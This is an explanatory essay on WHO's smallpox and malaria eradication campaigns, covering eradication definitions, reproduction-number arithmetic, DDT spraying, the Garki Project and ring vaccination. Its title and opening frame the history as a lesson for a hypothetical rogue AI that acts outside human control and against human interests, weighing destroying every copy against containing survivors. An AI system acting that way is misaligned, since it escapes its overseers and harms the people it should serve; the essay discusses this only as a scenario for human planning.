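# Eradication and control in the campaigns against smallpox and malaria, and what they suggest about a rogue AI

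## The two diseases, the two campaigns and the meaning of eradication

In 1955 the World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), committed WHO to eradicating malaria worldwide, and in 1959 it did the same for smallpox. Smallpox has been eradicated, and the last person to catch it naturally fell ill in October 1977. The malaria campaign freed many countries of the disease, but in 1969 the Assembly conceded that eradication was not yet feasible in others, and malaria still kills hundreds of thousands of people a year.

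The two outcomes bear on a choice people could face with a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against human interests. If such a system were still active after a disaster, people could try to destroy every running or recoverable copy, or they could accept that copies survive and restrict what those copies can reach and do. Public health officials have argued for more than a century about whether to eradicate a disease or control it, and much of the argument has been about what "eradication" and "control" mean.

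### Control, elimination and eradication

The economist Scott Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, defines control as a public policy that holds an infection below the level it would reach if people were left to protect themselves. Elimination is control strict enough to prevent an epidemic in a given area. Eradication is elimination everywhere at the same time.

The Dahlem Workshop, a 1997 meeting on the science of eradication, added the question of what people must keep doing afterwards. Dowdle summarises its answer in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*. A disease is controlled when it is reduced to a level that people locally accept, and the measures against it must continue. It is eliminated when new infections fall to zero in a defined area, but the measures must continue there too because the infection can return from outside. They can stop only after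 eradication, when new infections have fallen permanently to zero worldwide. Dowdle lists a further step, extinction, in which the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory. He gives no example of it, and smallpox does not qualify because laboratories still hold the virus.

A disease eliminated in one country can return from another. *Smallpox and its Eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the history published by WHO, describes how this happened in the Soviet Union in its chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. Compulsory vaccination stopped smallpox transmission throughout the country in 1936, but 537 cases were recorded between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing the virus in from Afghanistan and Iran. When Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication to the Assembly in 1958, he argued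 that countries in this position were spending large sums on vaccinating and revaccinating their people only because their neighbours still had smallpox. Malaria can also return after elimination. WHO certifies a country as malaria-free after three years without a locally acquired case, but *Holding the Line* (Cohen and Smith, 2009) lists countries where it later came back, including South Korea, which eliminated malaria in 1979 and had it again in 1993.

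In *Control and Eradication*, Miller, Barrett and Henderson distinguish control from eradication by cost and degree. Control can be achieved at many levels, each of which costs money every year, whereas eradication has either happened or it has not. Eradication requires that there are no patients, that the agent has no reservoir in nature (a place where it survives unseen and can start transmission again), and that laboratories keep any remaining stocks securely contained.

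*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) quotes the definition of eradication published in 1957 by WHO's Expert Committee on Malaria, which designed the campaign. Eradication meant ending transmission and removing the reservoir of infected people in a campaign "limited in time", and doing it so perfectly that when the campaign finished "there is no resumption of transmission". Control, by contrast, had no fixed duration. A regional director of UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, had already given his board a timetable in 1955 of four or five years of campaign followed by three years of consolidation.

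So the committee promised a stopping date that depended on near-perfect work, but its wording did not require eradication worldwide. WHO kept a register of countries that had achieved "eradication" within their own borders, which, as Nájera and colleagues note, is now called elimination. The older usage obscures the difference between clearing malaria from one country and clearing it from all of them. A country that meets the 1957 definition can stop spraying, but it has to keep watching for new cases because infected people can bring the parasite back across the border. Every country can stop both only when the parasite is gone from all of them.

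### A virus with a rash and a parasite with a mosquito

Variola, the virus that causes smallpox, has no animal host and spreads from person to person, mostly through close face-to-face contact. About two weeks after infection, the patient develops a fever and then a rash, which is densest on the face and limbs and leaves scars on most survivors. Health workers can therefore recognise most cases by sight, without a laboratory, and can tell from scars who has had the disease. Patients spread the virus little before the rash appears and stop spreading it after a few weeks, when the last scabs have fallen off. Survivors are then immune, usually for life. Vaccination gives similar protection for years without the illness. According to figures Barrett cites, smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, all of them in developing countries.

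Malaria is caused by a parasite, *Plasmodium*, which needs two hosts. A female *Anopheles* mosquito takes up the parasite when she bites an infected person. The parasite then develops inside her for a week or more, depending on temperature, before her bite can infect someone else. Of roughly 500 *Anopheles* species, about 70 can carry malaria, and 30 to 40 of those are important carriers. They differ in where they breed, when they bite and whether they rest indoors, so a measure that works against the mosquitoes in one region can fail against those in another.

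An untreated malaria infection typically lasts one to two years. The main symptom is fever, which many other illnesses also cause, and confirming a case requires a blood test. One species of the parasite, *Plasmodium vivax*, can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse months after the patient seemed well. Immunity is only partial. People who grow up with frequent infections become less ill from them over time, but many still carry parasites without symptoms and can pass them to mosquitoes. This protection also fades when exposure stops. Nájera and colleagues report that critics at the 1955 Assembly feared that a campaign that suppressed malaria for some years and then stopped would leave people less protected than before it began.

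### When an infection dies out

An infection's basic reproduction number, written R0, is the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population with no immunity and no control measures. The effective reproduction number is the same average under the immunity and control measures that actually exist. According to Miller and colleagues, stopping a disease requires people to push the effective number below 1 and keep it there, while also dealing with every reservoir.

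An imaginary infection has an R0 of 5. If vaccination protects seven in ten people, spread evenly through the population, three in ten remain susceptible, and each case infects three-tenths of five people, or 1.5 on average. A hundred cases lead to 150, and those to 225. If vaccination instead protects nine in ten, each case infects 0.5 people on average. A hundred cases then lead to 50, those to 25, and after seven rounds fewer than one remains.

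Vaccinators therefore do not have to reach everybody, but the number has to stay below 1 until the last infection is over. A round of smallpox infection takes two to three weeks, so seven rounds pass in a few months. A malaria infection can last for years, so a malaria campaign has to continue for years too. The number also varies from place to place with the density of people and, for malaria, of mosquitoes. Barrett concludes that eradication succeeds or fails in the locality with the least favourable conditions.

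### The malaria campaign, 1955 to 1969

Eradication had been attempted before the smallpox and malaria campaigns. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, decided in 1915 to help eradicate yellow fever, a viral disease that mosquitoes carry. According to Fenner and colleagues, success seemed close when no country in the Americas reported a case from April 1927 to March 1928. Then outbreaks began again in Brazil, and in 1932 investigators found that wild animals in the jungle carried the virus, a reservoir that work in the towns could not remove. Fred Soper, who directed the Foundation's work in Brazil, turned to eradicating mosquitoes instead. Between 1939 and 1940 a staff of about 4,000 cleared north-east Brazil of *Anopheles gambiae*, an African malaria mosquito that had arrived around 1930. Soper became the most forceful advocate of eradication as a policy.

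DDT made malaria eradication plausible. The insecticide, which came into use in the 1940s, stays active on house walls for months, killing mosquitoes that rest there after biting. Malaria disappeared from infected areas of Greece and Italy. The first reports of mosquitoes surviving DDT appeared in 1951, and supporters of eradication cited them as a reason to hurry. In May 1955 the Assembly adopted worldwide malaria eradication and, at the same session, rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic.

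By 1958, 63 countries had programmes, with 700 million people living in them. Time's *The War on Anopheles* described a $500 million campaign to wipe malaria off the map within ten years. Each national plan had the same four phases:

| Phase | When it began | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory | At the start of the programme | Surveying malaria and mosquitoes, mapping and numbering houses, training staff |
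| Attack | After the preparations; planned to last 3 to 5 years | Spraying the inside walls of all buildings twice a year; late in the phase, monthly house visits to find cases |
| Consolidation | When malaria fell below 1 case per 1,000 people | No routine spraying; finding and treating the remaining cases, with spraying only around them |
| Maintenance | After 3 years with no evidence of transmission | Continued watch by the ordinary health services |

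Planners expected countries to reach the maintenance phase within six to ten years. According to Nájera and colleagues, the Expert Committee later named stricter thresholds for ending spraying, first 0.5 and then 0.1 cases per 1,000 people a year.

The figures improved for a decade. The share of people in malarious areas who lived where the programme had reached consolidation or maintenance rose from about 26 percent in 1959 to about 59 percent in 1966. Then progress slowed, and some areas went back from consolidation to attack. The Assembly asked for a review in 1967, and in 1969 it accepted control as a valid step wherever eradication did not yet seem feasible, mainly for operational and financial reasons. It kept eradication as the ultimate goal, so the campaign's end date is open to some dispute. The epidemiologist Perez Yekutiel, whom Fenner and colleagues cite, prefers 1973, by which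 time the main donors had withdrawn.

### The smallpox campaign, 1959 to 1980

In 1959 smallpox was endemic (constantly present) in 59 countries with about 60 percent of the world's population, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The World Health Assembly voted unanimously that year to eradicate it. The plan was to vaccinate 80 percent of the population of each endemic area within four to five years, with national governments doing most of the work. Some 30 countries interrupted transmission over the next seven years, Miller and colleagues write, but the disease persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa.

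WHO began again in 1967 with the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, which had its own annual budget and a target of ten years. The Assembly had approved it by a very narrow margin. The last natural case occurred in October 1977, months after the target date. Independent commissions completed their certification in 1979, and the declaration of eradication followed in 1980. Fenner and his co-authors write in their closing chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, that smallpox was the first disease eradicated by deliberate worldwide action, more than 175 years after Edward Jenner demonstrated the vaccine.

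The malaria campaign looks poor beside that record, and in *Eradication* Henderson, who led the smallpox programme, calls it a costly failure. It did fail to meet its global aim, but it never covered the world. At the start WHO left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where transmission was heaviest and nobody knew how to stop it, so even flawless work everywhere else could not have achieved eradication in Barrett's sense. The campaign could still eliminate malaria country by country, and it made a good deal of progress. Nájera and colleagues conclude that many regions lost malaria permanently, although resurgences wiped out substantial gains in others. They add that most of the territory gained already had well-functioning control programmes, and that the countries on WHO's register had not been highly malarious initially.

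## How each campaign tried to stop transmission

Both campaigns had to push the effective reproduction number below 1. Vaccinators did this by reducing the number of people each smallpox patient could infect. Malaria teams had no vaccine, so they tried to kill mosquitoes before the parasites inside them could infect anyone.

### How many people vaccinators had to reach

If a share v of a population is immune, each patient infects R0 × (1 − v) people on average. That number is below 1 when v is above the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0.

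For smallpox, the threshold depends on which estimate of R0 is used. The British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated it at 4 to 6 in 2001, according to *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The 10 to 12 in the title applies to the start of an outbreak. An R0 of 4 gives a threshold of 75 percent, and an R0 of 6 gives 83 percent.

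Other researchers had published R0 values from about 2 to 20, which would put the threshold anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. Gani and Leach thought that the values of 10 to 20 came from outbreaks with unusually high transmission, and that the values around 2 were calculated without accounting for immunity people already had. If half of a patient's contacts are immune, a virus with an R0 of 4 infects only two people per case, and an observer who overlooks the immunity will mistake 2 for the R0.

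WHO originally aimed to vaccinate 80 percent of people in each endemic area. That target falls within the range of thresholds that Gani and Leach's estimate implies, but it left little margin because the threshold is the share of people who must be immune, and some vaccinations fail. If one in twenty fails and R0 is 6, vaccinators have to reach 88 percent of the population to make 83 percent immune.

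### A vaccine that could travel

The vaccine contained live vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus that seldom causes serious illness but leaves people immune to smallpox. One dose gave strong protection for at least five years and weaker protection for much longer. Even a dose given within about three days after exposure usually prevented the disease or made it milder. A successful vaccination left a scar, so a supervisor could later check a vaccinator's work by looking at villagers' arms.

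Heat was a serious obstacle at first, because liquid vaccine lost its strength within days in a tropical climate and most villages had no refrigerator. In the early 1950s Leslie Collier, of the Lister Institute in London, worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine on a commercial scale. Freeze-drying removes the water and leaves a powder, which vaccinators dissolved shortly before use. WHO's standard required the powder to keep its strength for four weeks at 37°C, long enough for a team to carry it to places without electricity.

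Vaccinators also needed a simple way to get the vaccine into the skin. The older method of scratching the skin through a drop of vaccine wasted much of the drop and took practice. In the 1960s Benjamin Rubin, of the American company Wyeth, devised the bifurcated needle, a short steel wire with two prongs at one end. The vaccinator dipped the needle in the vaccine, so that the prongs held a single dose, and then pricked the arm about 15 times within a few seconds. The needle used roughly a quarter as much vaccine as the older methods, and teams could boil and reuse it. People without medical training learned the technique in minutes, so the programme could recruit vaccinators locally.

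One visit from a smallpox vaccinator protected a person for years, wherever that person later travelled. The malaria campaign had no comparable protection to offer, so its teams had to return to every house once or twice a year.

### How smallpox survived high coverage

The threshold calculation assumes that immune people are spread evenly through the population, but they rarely were. Suppose R0 is 5, which makes the threshold 80 percent, and a country has vaccinated 85 percent of its people. Nine-tenths of the population live in districts with 90 percent coverage, where each case infects 0.5 people on average. The other tenth live in crowded settlements with 40 percent coverage, where each case infects three. The national figure is above the threshold, yet smallpox keeps spreading in the settlements and from there to the rest of the country.

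Vaccinators could easily produce such a pattern. Schoolchildren were easy to vaccinate repeatedly, while migrants and people without a fixed home were hard to find, and a count of doses does not show how many went to people who had already been vaccinated. Births also lower coverage. In a country with 40 births per 1,000 people a year, about a sixth of the population is under five, so a campaign that vaccinates everybody and then stops for five years leaves about that share unprotected.

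R0 rises with crowding, so a city can need higher coverage than the countryside around it. In parts of India, outbreaks continued even where vaccinators had apparently reached more than 80 percent of the population.

The village of Saiwara in India is an extreme case. *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) lists an outbreak there in 1968 in which 40 people caught smallpox, although only 8 percent of the population was susceptible. If the villagers had mixed evenly and R0 had been 6, each case should have infected about 0.5 people, and one imported case should have led to an outbreak of about two cases, including the imported one. With even mixing, the outbreak could have grown only if R0 was above 12.5. Perhaps the susceptible villagers lived close together, or perhaps some people whom investigators counted as immune had lost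 their protection. In either case, the village-wide figure of 8 percent was a poor guide to the risk of an outbreak.

To vaccinate a larger share of the population, the smallpox programme would have had to find the people its vaccinators had already failed to reach. From 1967 it therefore added ring vaccination, in which teams found each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it.

### Macdonald's argument for killing adult mosquitoes

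Ronald Ross, who demonstrated in 1897 that mosquitoes transmit malaria, soon asked how many of them people would have to kill. In 1902 he reasoned that halving the mosquitoes would halve the number of people they infected. The remaining mosquitoes would then find fewer infected people to bite, so he guessed that infections would eventually fall to a quarter. *Ross, Macdonald, and a Theory for the Dynamics and Control* (Smith, Battle and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Ross went on to derive a critical density of mosquitoes, below which malaria dies out even though some mosquitoes survive.

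In the 1950s the British malariologist George Macdonald found that the length of a mosquito's life matters far more than the number of mosquitoes. A mosquito that dies before the parasite has finished developing inside her infects nobody. In 1964 C. Garrett-Jones put the mosquito's part of Macdonald's reasoning into a single quantity, vectorial capacity. It is the number of future infectious bites that mosquitoes pick up from one infectious person in a day:

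C = m a² pⁿ / (−ln p)

Here m is the number of mosquitoes per person, and a is the average number of times a mosquito bites a human per day. The probability that a mosquito survives one day is p, and n is the number of days the parasite needs to develop inside the mosquito. The mosquitoes' daily death rate is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula describes how the parasite passes from one person to the next. Mosquitoes bite the infectious person m × a times per day. A share pⁿ of those mosquitoes survive the n days until the parasite can infect someone else. The survivors live for another 1/(−ln p) days on average and bite humans a times per day. Multiplying these quantities gives C. The biting rate appears twice because a mosquito has to bite one person to pick up the parasite and another to pass it on.

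Take a village with ten mosquitoes per person, each of which bites a human every second day (a = 0.5), and a parasite that needs ten days to develop:

| Daily survival (p) | Mosquitoes that live 10 days | Average further life | Vectorial capacity (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 9.5 days | 8.3 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 4.5 days | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 2.8 days | 0.2 |

Cutting mosquitoes' daily survival from 0.9 to 0.8 divides vectorial capacity by about 7, and cutting it to 0.7 divides vectorial capacity by about 42. Halving the number of mosquitoes, for example by draining half of their breeding sites, only halves vectorial capacity, to 4.1.

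Even a vectorial capacity of 0.2 is too high to stop malaria, because it counts only the infectious bites that result from mosquitoes biting an infectious person on a single day, and a person with malaria stays infectious for many days. *The Garki Project* (Molineaux and Gramiccia, 1980) reports a seasonal peak of about 40 in northern Nigeria, about 2,000 times the critical level, which implies a critical level of about 0.02. Daily mosquito survival in the imaginary village has to fall to about 0.58 to reach that level.

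DDT seemed able to do that. A mosquito that bites every second day and then rests on a wall meets the insecticide about five times while the parasite develops. If its natural chance of surviving each day is 90 percent, it has an 81 percent chance of living from one meal to the next. If the DDT kills 58 percent of the mosquitoes that rest on the wall, that chance drops to 34 percent, equivalent to a 58 percent chance of surviving each day. So DDT only had to kill somewhat more than half of the mosquitoes after each meal. It did not have to prevent bites or kill every mosquito on first contact.

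Nájera and colleagues describe how Macdonald's model strengthened the case for a worldwide campaign. Field trials had already shown that DDT could stop transmission and that malaria did not always return when spraying ended. In the 1930s, sprayers had used pyrethrum, an insecticide made from flowers, on walls, but they had to apply it every week, which ruled it out for large rural areas. DDT needed one or two applications a year. The planners were so confident in it that they abandoned draining marshes and preventing bites, and at first thought even antimalarial drugs were unnecessary.

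### What the argument assumed

Macdonald's reasoning implies a large effect only if the insecticide shortens the lives of nearly all the mosquitoes, which requires them to rest indoors after biting and sprayers to treat every house. Molineaux and Gramiccia list further simplifying assumptions in vectorial capacity itself, including that a mosquito's chance of survival does not change with age and that all the mosquitoes are alike in how long they live and whom they bite.

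Even a few mosquitoes that avoid the insecticide can sustain transmission. Suppose that one mosquito in ten in the imaginary village always rests outdoors. Even if DDT killed all the others at once, these mosquitoes would keep their natural daily survival of 0.9 and produce a vectorial capacity of 0.83, about 40 times the critical level. Vectorial capacity would fall below that level only if fewer than one mosquito in 400 escaped the insecticide.

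Spraying works much better if every mosquito rests outdoors one time in ten, at random. Each then lands on a sprayed wall sooner or later, and vectorial capacity falls to about 0.04. A small group that always avoids the walls is therefore far more damaging than a whole population that sometimes does. The campaign's rule of total coverage follows from the same arithmetic, because an unsprayed house also gives mosquitoes a place to survive.

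Spraying also does nothing for people who already carry the parasite. If teams stop too early, the DDT wears off, the mosquitoes live longer again and transmission restarts from the remaining carriers. How long people remain carriers depends on the species of parasite. Without treatment, most infections with *Plasmodium falciparum*, the species that causes most malaria deaths, end within about a year, and few last longer than two. *P. vivax* can cause relapses for about three years. *P. malariae*, which causes milder illness, can persist in the blood for decades.

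An attack phase of three to five years was therefore long enough for nearly all *P. falciparum* infections and most *P. vivax* infections to die out, provided that spraying had stopped transmission from the beginning. It could not outlast *P. malariae* infections, which was one reason to keep looking for and treating carriers after spraying ended.

### Why WHO left out most of tropical Africa

Published estimates of malaria's R0 in 121 African populations range from about 1 to more than 3,000. The median is 115, and half of the estimates lie between 30 and 815. To end transmission, a programme has to reduce it by a factor greater than R0 and keep it that low. At the median, that is a cut of more than 99 percent. The estimates depend heavily on the method. In one area of Papua New Guinea, a calculation from infectious bites suggests an R0 above 500, while one from the ages at which people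 acquire antibodies gave about 7.

WHO had no such estimates when it began the campaign in 1955. In the foreword to Molineaux and Gramiccia's book, T. Lepes, the director of WHO's malaria programme, writes that the campaign left Africa out because of the presumed intensity of transmission and the lack of health services. Some malariologists also thought intervention could do harm. In 1934 the British malariologist James had suggested leaving young African children untreated during their first attack so that they could develop some immunity. Others feared that interfering with the population's immunity would make malaria more severe in older children and adults.

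Governments and WHO tested spraying in Africa in more than 20 pilot projects during the 1950s and early 1960s. Malaria disappeared from Mauritius and Réunion under the standard eradication methods. Results were good in tropical forest and in the highlands, but poor in the lowland savanna. In western Sokoto, in northern Nigeria, years of DDT spraying seemed to interrupt transmission for most of the year, but it resumed at the height of the rains. Around Bobo-Dioulasso, in what is now Burkina Faso, researchers found that insecticides slowed transmission but didn't stop it anywhere. At Kankiya, also in northern Nigeria, a later project combined frequent DDT spraying with drugs for at least 80 percent of the population every two months, but transmission continued.

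Molineaux and Gramiccia explain the omission a little differently from Lepes. They write that years of largely unsuccessful attempts produced a sense of defeatism, which kept tropical Africa out of both the eradication campaign and any extended programme of control. The lack of extended control is harder to defend. Evidence that spraying could not end transmission in the savanna was a good reason not to promise eradication there, but it did not show that reducing malaria was pointless. Nájera and colleagues report that WHO set up a "pre-eradication programme" in 1962, mainly for Africa, to build the health services a campaign would need, though nobody had worked out the minimum level of services required.

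### The Garki Project

The pilot projects did not show whether spraying had failed in the savanna because the teams did it badly or because the method could not work there. From 1969 to 1976 WHO and the Nigerian government tried to find out in Garki District, in northern Nigeria. They spent more on treatment and supervision than an ordinary programme could afford, so that poor work would not explain a failure.

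The researchers spent 18 months measuring mosquitoes and infections before they intervened. People in the most heavily infested village they studied received 145 infectious bites in a year, 132 of them in the wet season. Children aged one to eight were tested eight times over about a year and a half, and all of them had *P. falciparum* in their blood at least once.

From April 1972 to October 1973 the teams treated three groups of villages and left others untreated for comparison. They sprayed propoxur instead of DDT because it was probably the most effective insecticide available and they expected its vapour to affect some mosquitoes that rested outdoors. In two of the groups they also gave everyone a combination of the antimalarial drugs sulfalene and pyrimethamine.

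| Treatment | Villages | People | Effect on *P. falciparum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propoxur every two months around the wet season | 104 | 32,828 | Share of people infected was 15% below the expected level in the first wet season and 26% below it in the second |
| The same spraying, plus drugs every 10 weeks | 54 | 14,129 | 2% of people infected in the dry season; up to 28% in the second wet season |
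| The same spraying, plus drugs every 2 weeks in the wet season and every 10 weeks in the dry season | 6 | 1,810 | 1% infected in the dry season; no more than 5% in the wet season |

The teams did their work well. In the villages that the researchers followed closely, they completely sprayed 99 percent of huts on average. Drug distributors went from compound to compound, called people by name and watched them swallow the dose, reaching about 85 percent of residents in each round. They left infants untreated until a blood test found parasites, so that new infections would show whether transmission was continuing. Infants in all three groups were still becoming infected, which showed that it was.

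Spraying alone cut vectorial capacity by about 90 percent, but a tenth of the seasonal peak was still about 200 times the critical level. A person who had been receiving 145 infectious bites a year would still receive more than one a month after a 90 percent cut. That is enough to keep reinfecting most people, so the large drop in transmission reduced infections only slightly.

Molineaux and Gramiccia then examined possible reasons why transmission had continued in Garki. Poor coverage could not explain it, and neither could resistance to the insecticide or the drugs. Propoxur killed the mosquitoes that touched it, and the local parasites were fully susceptible to the drugs. If mosquitoes had been flying in from outside, spraying should have worked less well close to unsprayed villages, but the researchers found no such pattern. Villagers who travelled did not add significantly to the reservoir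 of parasites.

The two remaining causes were that transmission had been extremely intense to begin with and that a significant part of the mosquito population rested outdoors after biting. The same mosquitoes seem to have rested outdoors each time, since the researchers linked resting habits to inherited differences in the mosquitoes' chromosomes. Garki thus had a small group of mosquitoes that was permanently protected from the insecticide, which Macdonald left out of his reasoning. A trial of another insecticide, fenitrothion, at Kisumu in Kenya had a much greater effect on mosquitoes from the same group of species, and Molineaux and Gramiccia attribute most of the difference to the Kenyan mosquitoes resting indoors.

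Some people took the drugs in nearly every round, while others repeatedly missed them. If each round had reached a random 85 percent of residents, only about three people in 1,000 would have missed three rounds in a row. Those who repeatedly missed the drugs could go on infecting mosquitoes, much as unvaccinated groups kept smallpox going in countries with high average coverage.

The spraying lasted 18 months, which may have been too short a test, since the campaign's own plan allowed three to five years. Molineaux and Gramiccia expected that more spraying would have lowered infections somewhat further in the villages with the fewest mosquitoes. Infections had already settled at a new level in the villages with the most mosquitoes and under both drug schedules, and they thought that continuing would probably not have changed the result. They were confident that their findings applied to the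 whole dry savanna belt south of the Sahara. Their explanation does not apply to every part of Africa, as the islands and the Kisumu trial show.

The most intensive treatment still helped while it lasted. Children had fewer fevers and were better nourished, and malaria control significantly reduced the infant death rate. In the first wet season after the frequent drug rounds ended, infections temporarily rose above the level in untreated villages, which indicates that people had lost some immunity. The researchers found no matching rise in fever, but they could not rule out that one would follow a longer period of protection.

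Molineaux and Gramiccia proposed that every village in the rural savanna have a steady supply of chloroquine, then the standard malaria drug, at cost price, so that people could treat fevers themselves. This would prevent many deaths but leave transmission unchanged. They did not recommend spraying or mass drug treatment there. The combination that came closest to stopping malaria was too expensive to use widely or for long, and prolonged use might have bred resistant parasites.

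## Finding the last cases and proving that none remain

Smallpox could keep circulating among people vaccinators had missed, even where vaccination coverage was very high. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, which draws lessons for malaria from the smallpox programme, reports that more than 95 percent of Central Java's 23 million people had been vaccinated by 1969. Over 1,700 people there still caught smallpox that year, nearly all of them unvaccinated. India reached its goal of 80 percent vaccination coverage in 1973 but recorded 88,114 cases that year, according to *Herd immunity*, an article about COVID-19.

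Teams would have had to find more than a million people to vaccinate everyone still unvaccinated in Central Java. Ring vaccination starts with the patients, and there were only 1,700 of them.

### How ring vaccination works

The idea is older than WHO's programme. The English town of Leicester introduced prompt notification, isolation and quarantine of smallpox cases in 1877 (Sharma, Sharma and Singh, *Etymologia*, 2024). Shortly after the Second World War, C. W. Dixon faced an outbreak in Tripolitania, now part of Libya, with very little vaccine. He told his workers to vaccinate the people in tents where someone was ill, and to move on to the surrounding tents only if they had vaccine left. The outbreak soon ended, and Dixon coined the term "ring vaccination", according to Lane's *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* (2006). William Foege, the American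 doctor whose work in Nigeria did most to spread the method, compares it to firefighting, where people pour water on the burning house and not on its neighbours.

A team first had to hear of a case. WHO asked every health post to report each week how many smallpox patients it had seen, even if it had seen none, because the areas that sent no reports were often the ones with large undiscovered epidemics. Many patients never went to a health post, and only about 5 percent of cases in Nigeria entered the official figures. Teams therefore went to schools and markets, showed people a picture of a patient and asked whether they had seen a similar rash. Children were especially well informed, and Fenner and colleagues write that a short visit to one school could bring news from villages 5 to 10 kilometres away.

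A team member then examined the patient to confirm that the rash was smallpox and not, for example, chickenpox. Next the team asked where the patient had been about two weeks earlier and who had been ill there. Every case came from an earlier one, so the answer could lead to another outbreak that nobody had reported. In Brazil, investigators who followed up a reported case found 50 others on average.

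This tracing was feasible because there were far fewer chains of infection than cases. With about two weeks between one case and the next, an unbroken chain produces at least 25 cases a year, so a country with 500 cases a year has no more than about 20 chains to break.

The team listed the patient's close contacts, beginning with the household, and vaccinated them. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. The team then vaccinated the contacts' own contacts, often the whole village, in case a vaccination had failed or the team had missed someone. Teams often stayed overnight to reach people who spent the day at market or in distant fields.

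Meanwhile the patient stayed at home, where vaccinated relatives cared for them. Hospitals often spread the disease, because many placed smallpox patients in wards with other patients and let visitors come and go. Programme staff called such hospitals "smallpox transmission hospitals".

Finally, someone had to watch the contacts and isolate any who developed a fever. In the last years of the programme, a vaccinator stayed in the village for 28 days, and later 42 days, after the last patient fell ill. Forty-two days is enough for about three rounds of infection, so anyone the team had missed would have developed a rash by then. The team searched the area once more before it took the outbreak off its list.

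### Why smallpox suited the method

Villagers could recognise the smallpox rash and report cases themselves, and nearly everyone who was infectious already had the rash. Most infectious people were in bed at home, so they infected relatives and visitors whom the family could name. Lane reports that researchers placed dishes for growing virus around patients in a smallpox hospital and detected the virus only within six feet of them.

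Smallpox also spread slowly enough for teams to catch up with it. *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of the WHO history, puts the interval between one round of cases and the next at 10 to 14 days. Measles would have been much harder to contain. In West Africa one case often led to six or more others, whereas a smallpox patient rarely infected three or more people. Travellers brought smallpox to Europe 47 times between 1950 and 1971, and 13 of those times nobody else caught it. The average was 15 cases, and more than half of the patients caught it in hospital.

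These observations are consistent with the British estimate of 4 to 6 for R0, because many people there were already immune. Smallpox therefore spread more slowly than it would have without earlier vaccination.

Smallpox had no long-term carriers and no known animal hosts, so once a team had broken every chain of transmission in an area, the virus could return only from outside. Even in one heavily infected Indian district, researchers found smallpox in no more than 1 percent of the villages at any time. Outbreaks were also seasonal, so a team that contained the few in the low season could prevent many more in the months that followed.

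### Eastern Nigeria

In December 1966 Foege was in eastern Nigeria for CDC, the American public health agency, to prepare a mass vaccination campaign. He was still waiting for vehicles and other supplies when a missionary told him about smallpox in a village. He and his colleagues borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads, and the outbreak of 19 cases stopped in four weeks. Missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, which ended within three weeks. Fenner and colleagues note that relatively few people in the area had been vaccinated since an epidemic in 1950, so widespread immunity probably doesn't explain why the outbreaks ended so quickly.

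The team then arranged weekly radio reports from hospitals and missions. Most cases were near the region's northern border, so the vaccinators concentrated there. By the end of June 1967, smallpox transmission seemed to have ended in the Eastern Region, after six months of work according to Fenner and colleagues, or five according to Lane. Vaccinators had reached only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people.

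That figure overstates the power of ring vaccination. The 750,000 included people vaccinated in mass campaigns in the city of Abakaliki and around Enugu, the regional capital. Earlier outbreaks had also usually begun along the northern border and spread south, so most of the region appears to have had no continuous transmission of its own. The teams therefore mainly had to clear the north to free the region's 12 million people of smallpox.

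After Foege's team finished its mass vaccination campaign in Abakaliki, an independent survey found that 88 percent of the population had been successfully vaccinated. Shortly afterwards, 33 people in the city caught smallpox. If the inhabitants had mixed evenly and R0 had been 6, one imported case would have led to about four cases on average, including the first. But most of the patients belonged to the Faith Tabernacle Church, whose members refused vaccination. A second campaign of the same kind would probably have missed the church's members again.

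In June 1968 Foege proposed that the West and Central African countries with smallpox give priority to finding outbreaks, beginning in September, when cases were fewest. Active searches found 5 percent of the known cases in the first half of that year and 67 percent in October. The monthly total fell from 265 in October to 140 in December, even though teams were searching much harder. The last known case in the region occurred in May 1970.

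### House-to-house searches in India

By September 1973 transmission continued in only five countries: Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan. The methods that had worked in Africa made little progress in northern India, which was much more densely populated. Fenner and colleagues also blame health staff who concealed cases because their supervisors took any case as a sign of poor vaccination work. Patients travelled long distances too. Teams traced the sources of outbreaks in 1974 and 1975 and found that 18 percent had come from outside the state, compared with only 2 percent from outside the region in Ethiopia.

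WHO and Indian staff decided to search every village. More than 120,000 health workers took part, each visiting one to three villages a day, so that they could cover a state within 7 to 10 days. They repeated the search every four to eight weeks in infected areas. The first search uncovered more than 10,000 cases, far more than anyone had expected.

The search should have found even more cases. Supervisors reported that workers had searched 90 percent of the villages, but surveillance teams checked and found that the workers had covered fewer than half. From then on, assessors independently checked 5 to 20 percent of localities and increasingly chose the ones that workers were most likely to have skipped, such as remote or very poor villages. Workers had to search a whole area again if they had missed more than 15 percent of its villages, a limit the assessors later lowered to 10 percent.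 After each search, the assessors visited 3 million households in 107,000 villages.

The organisers also had to give people reasons to report cases. At first, health workers who found an outbreak often had to help contain it. This discouraged them from finding any, so the programme assigned containment to other staff. In early 1974 most Indian states offered 50 rupees for reporting a case, when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less. Many health workers kept quiet about the reward because they wanted it for themselves. The programme solved this by paying separate rewards to the person who reported the case and the worker who investigated it.

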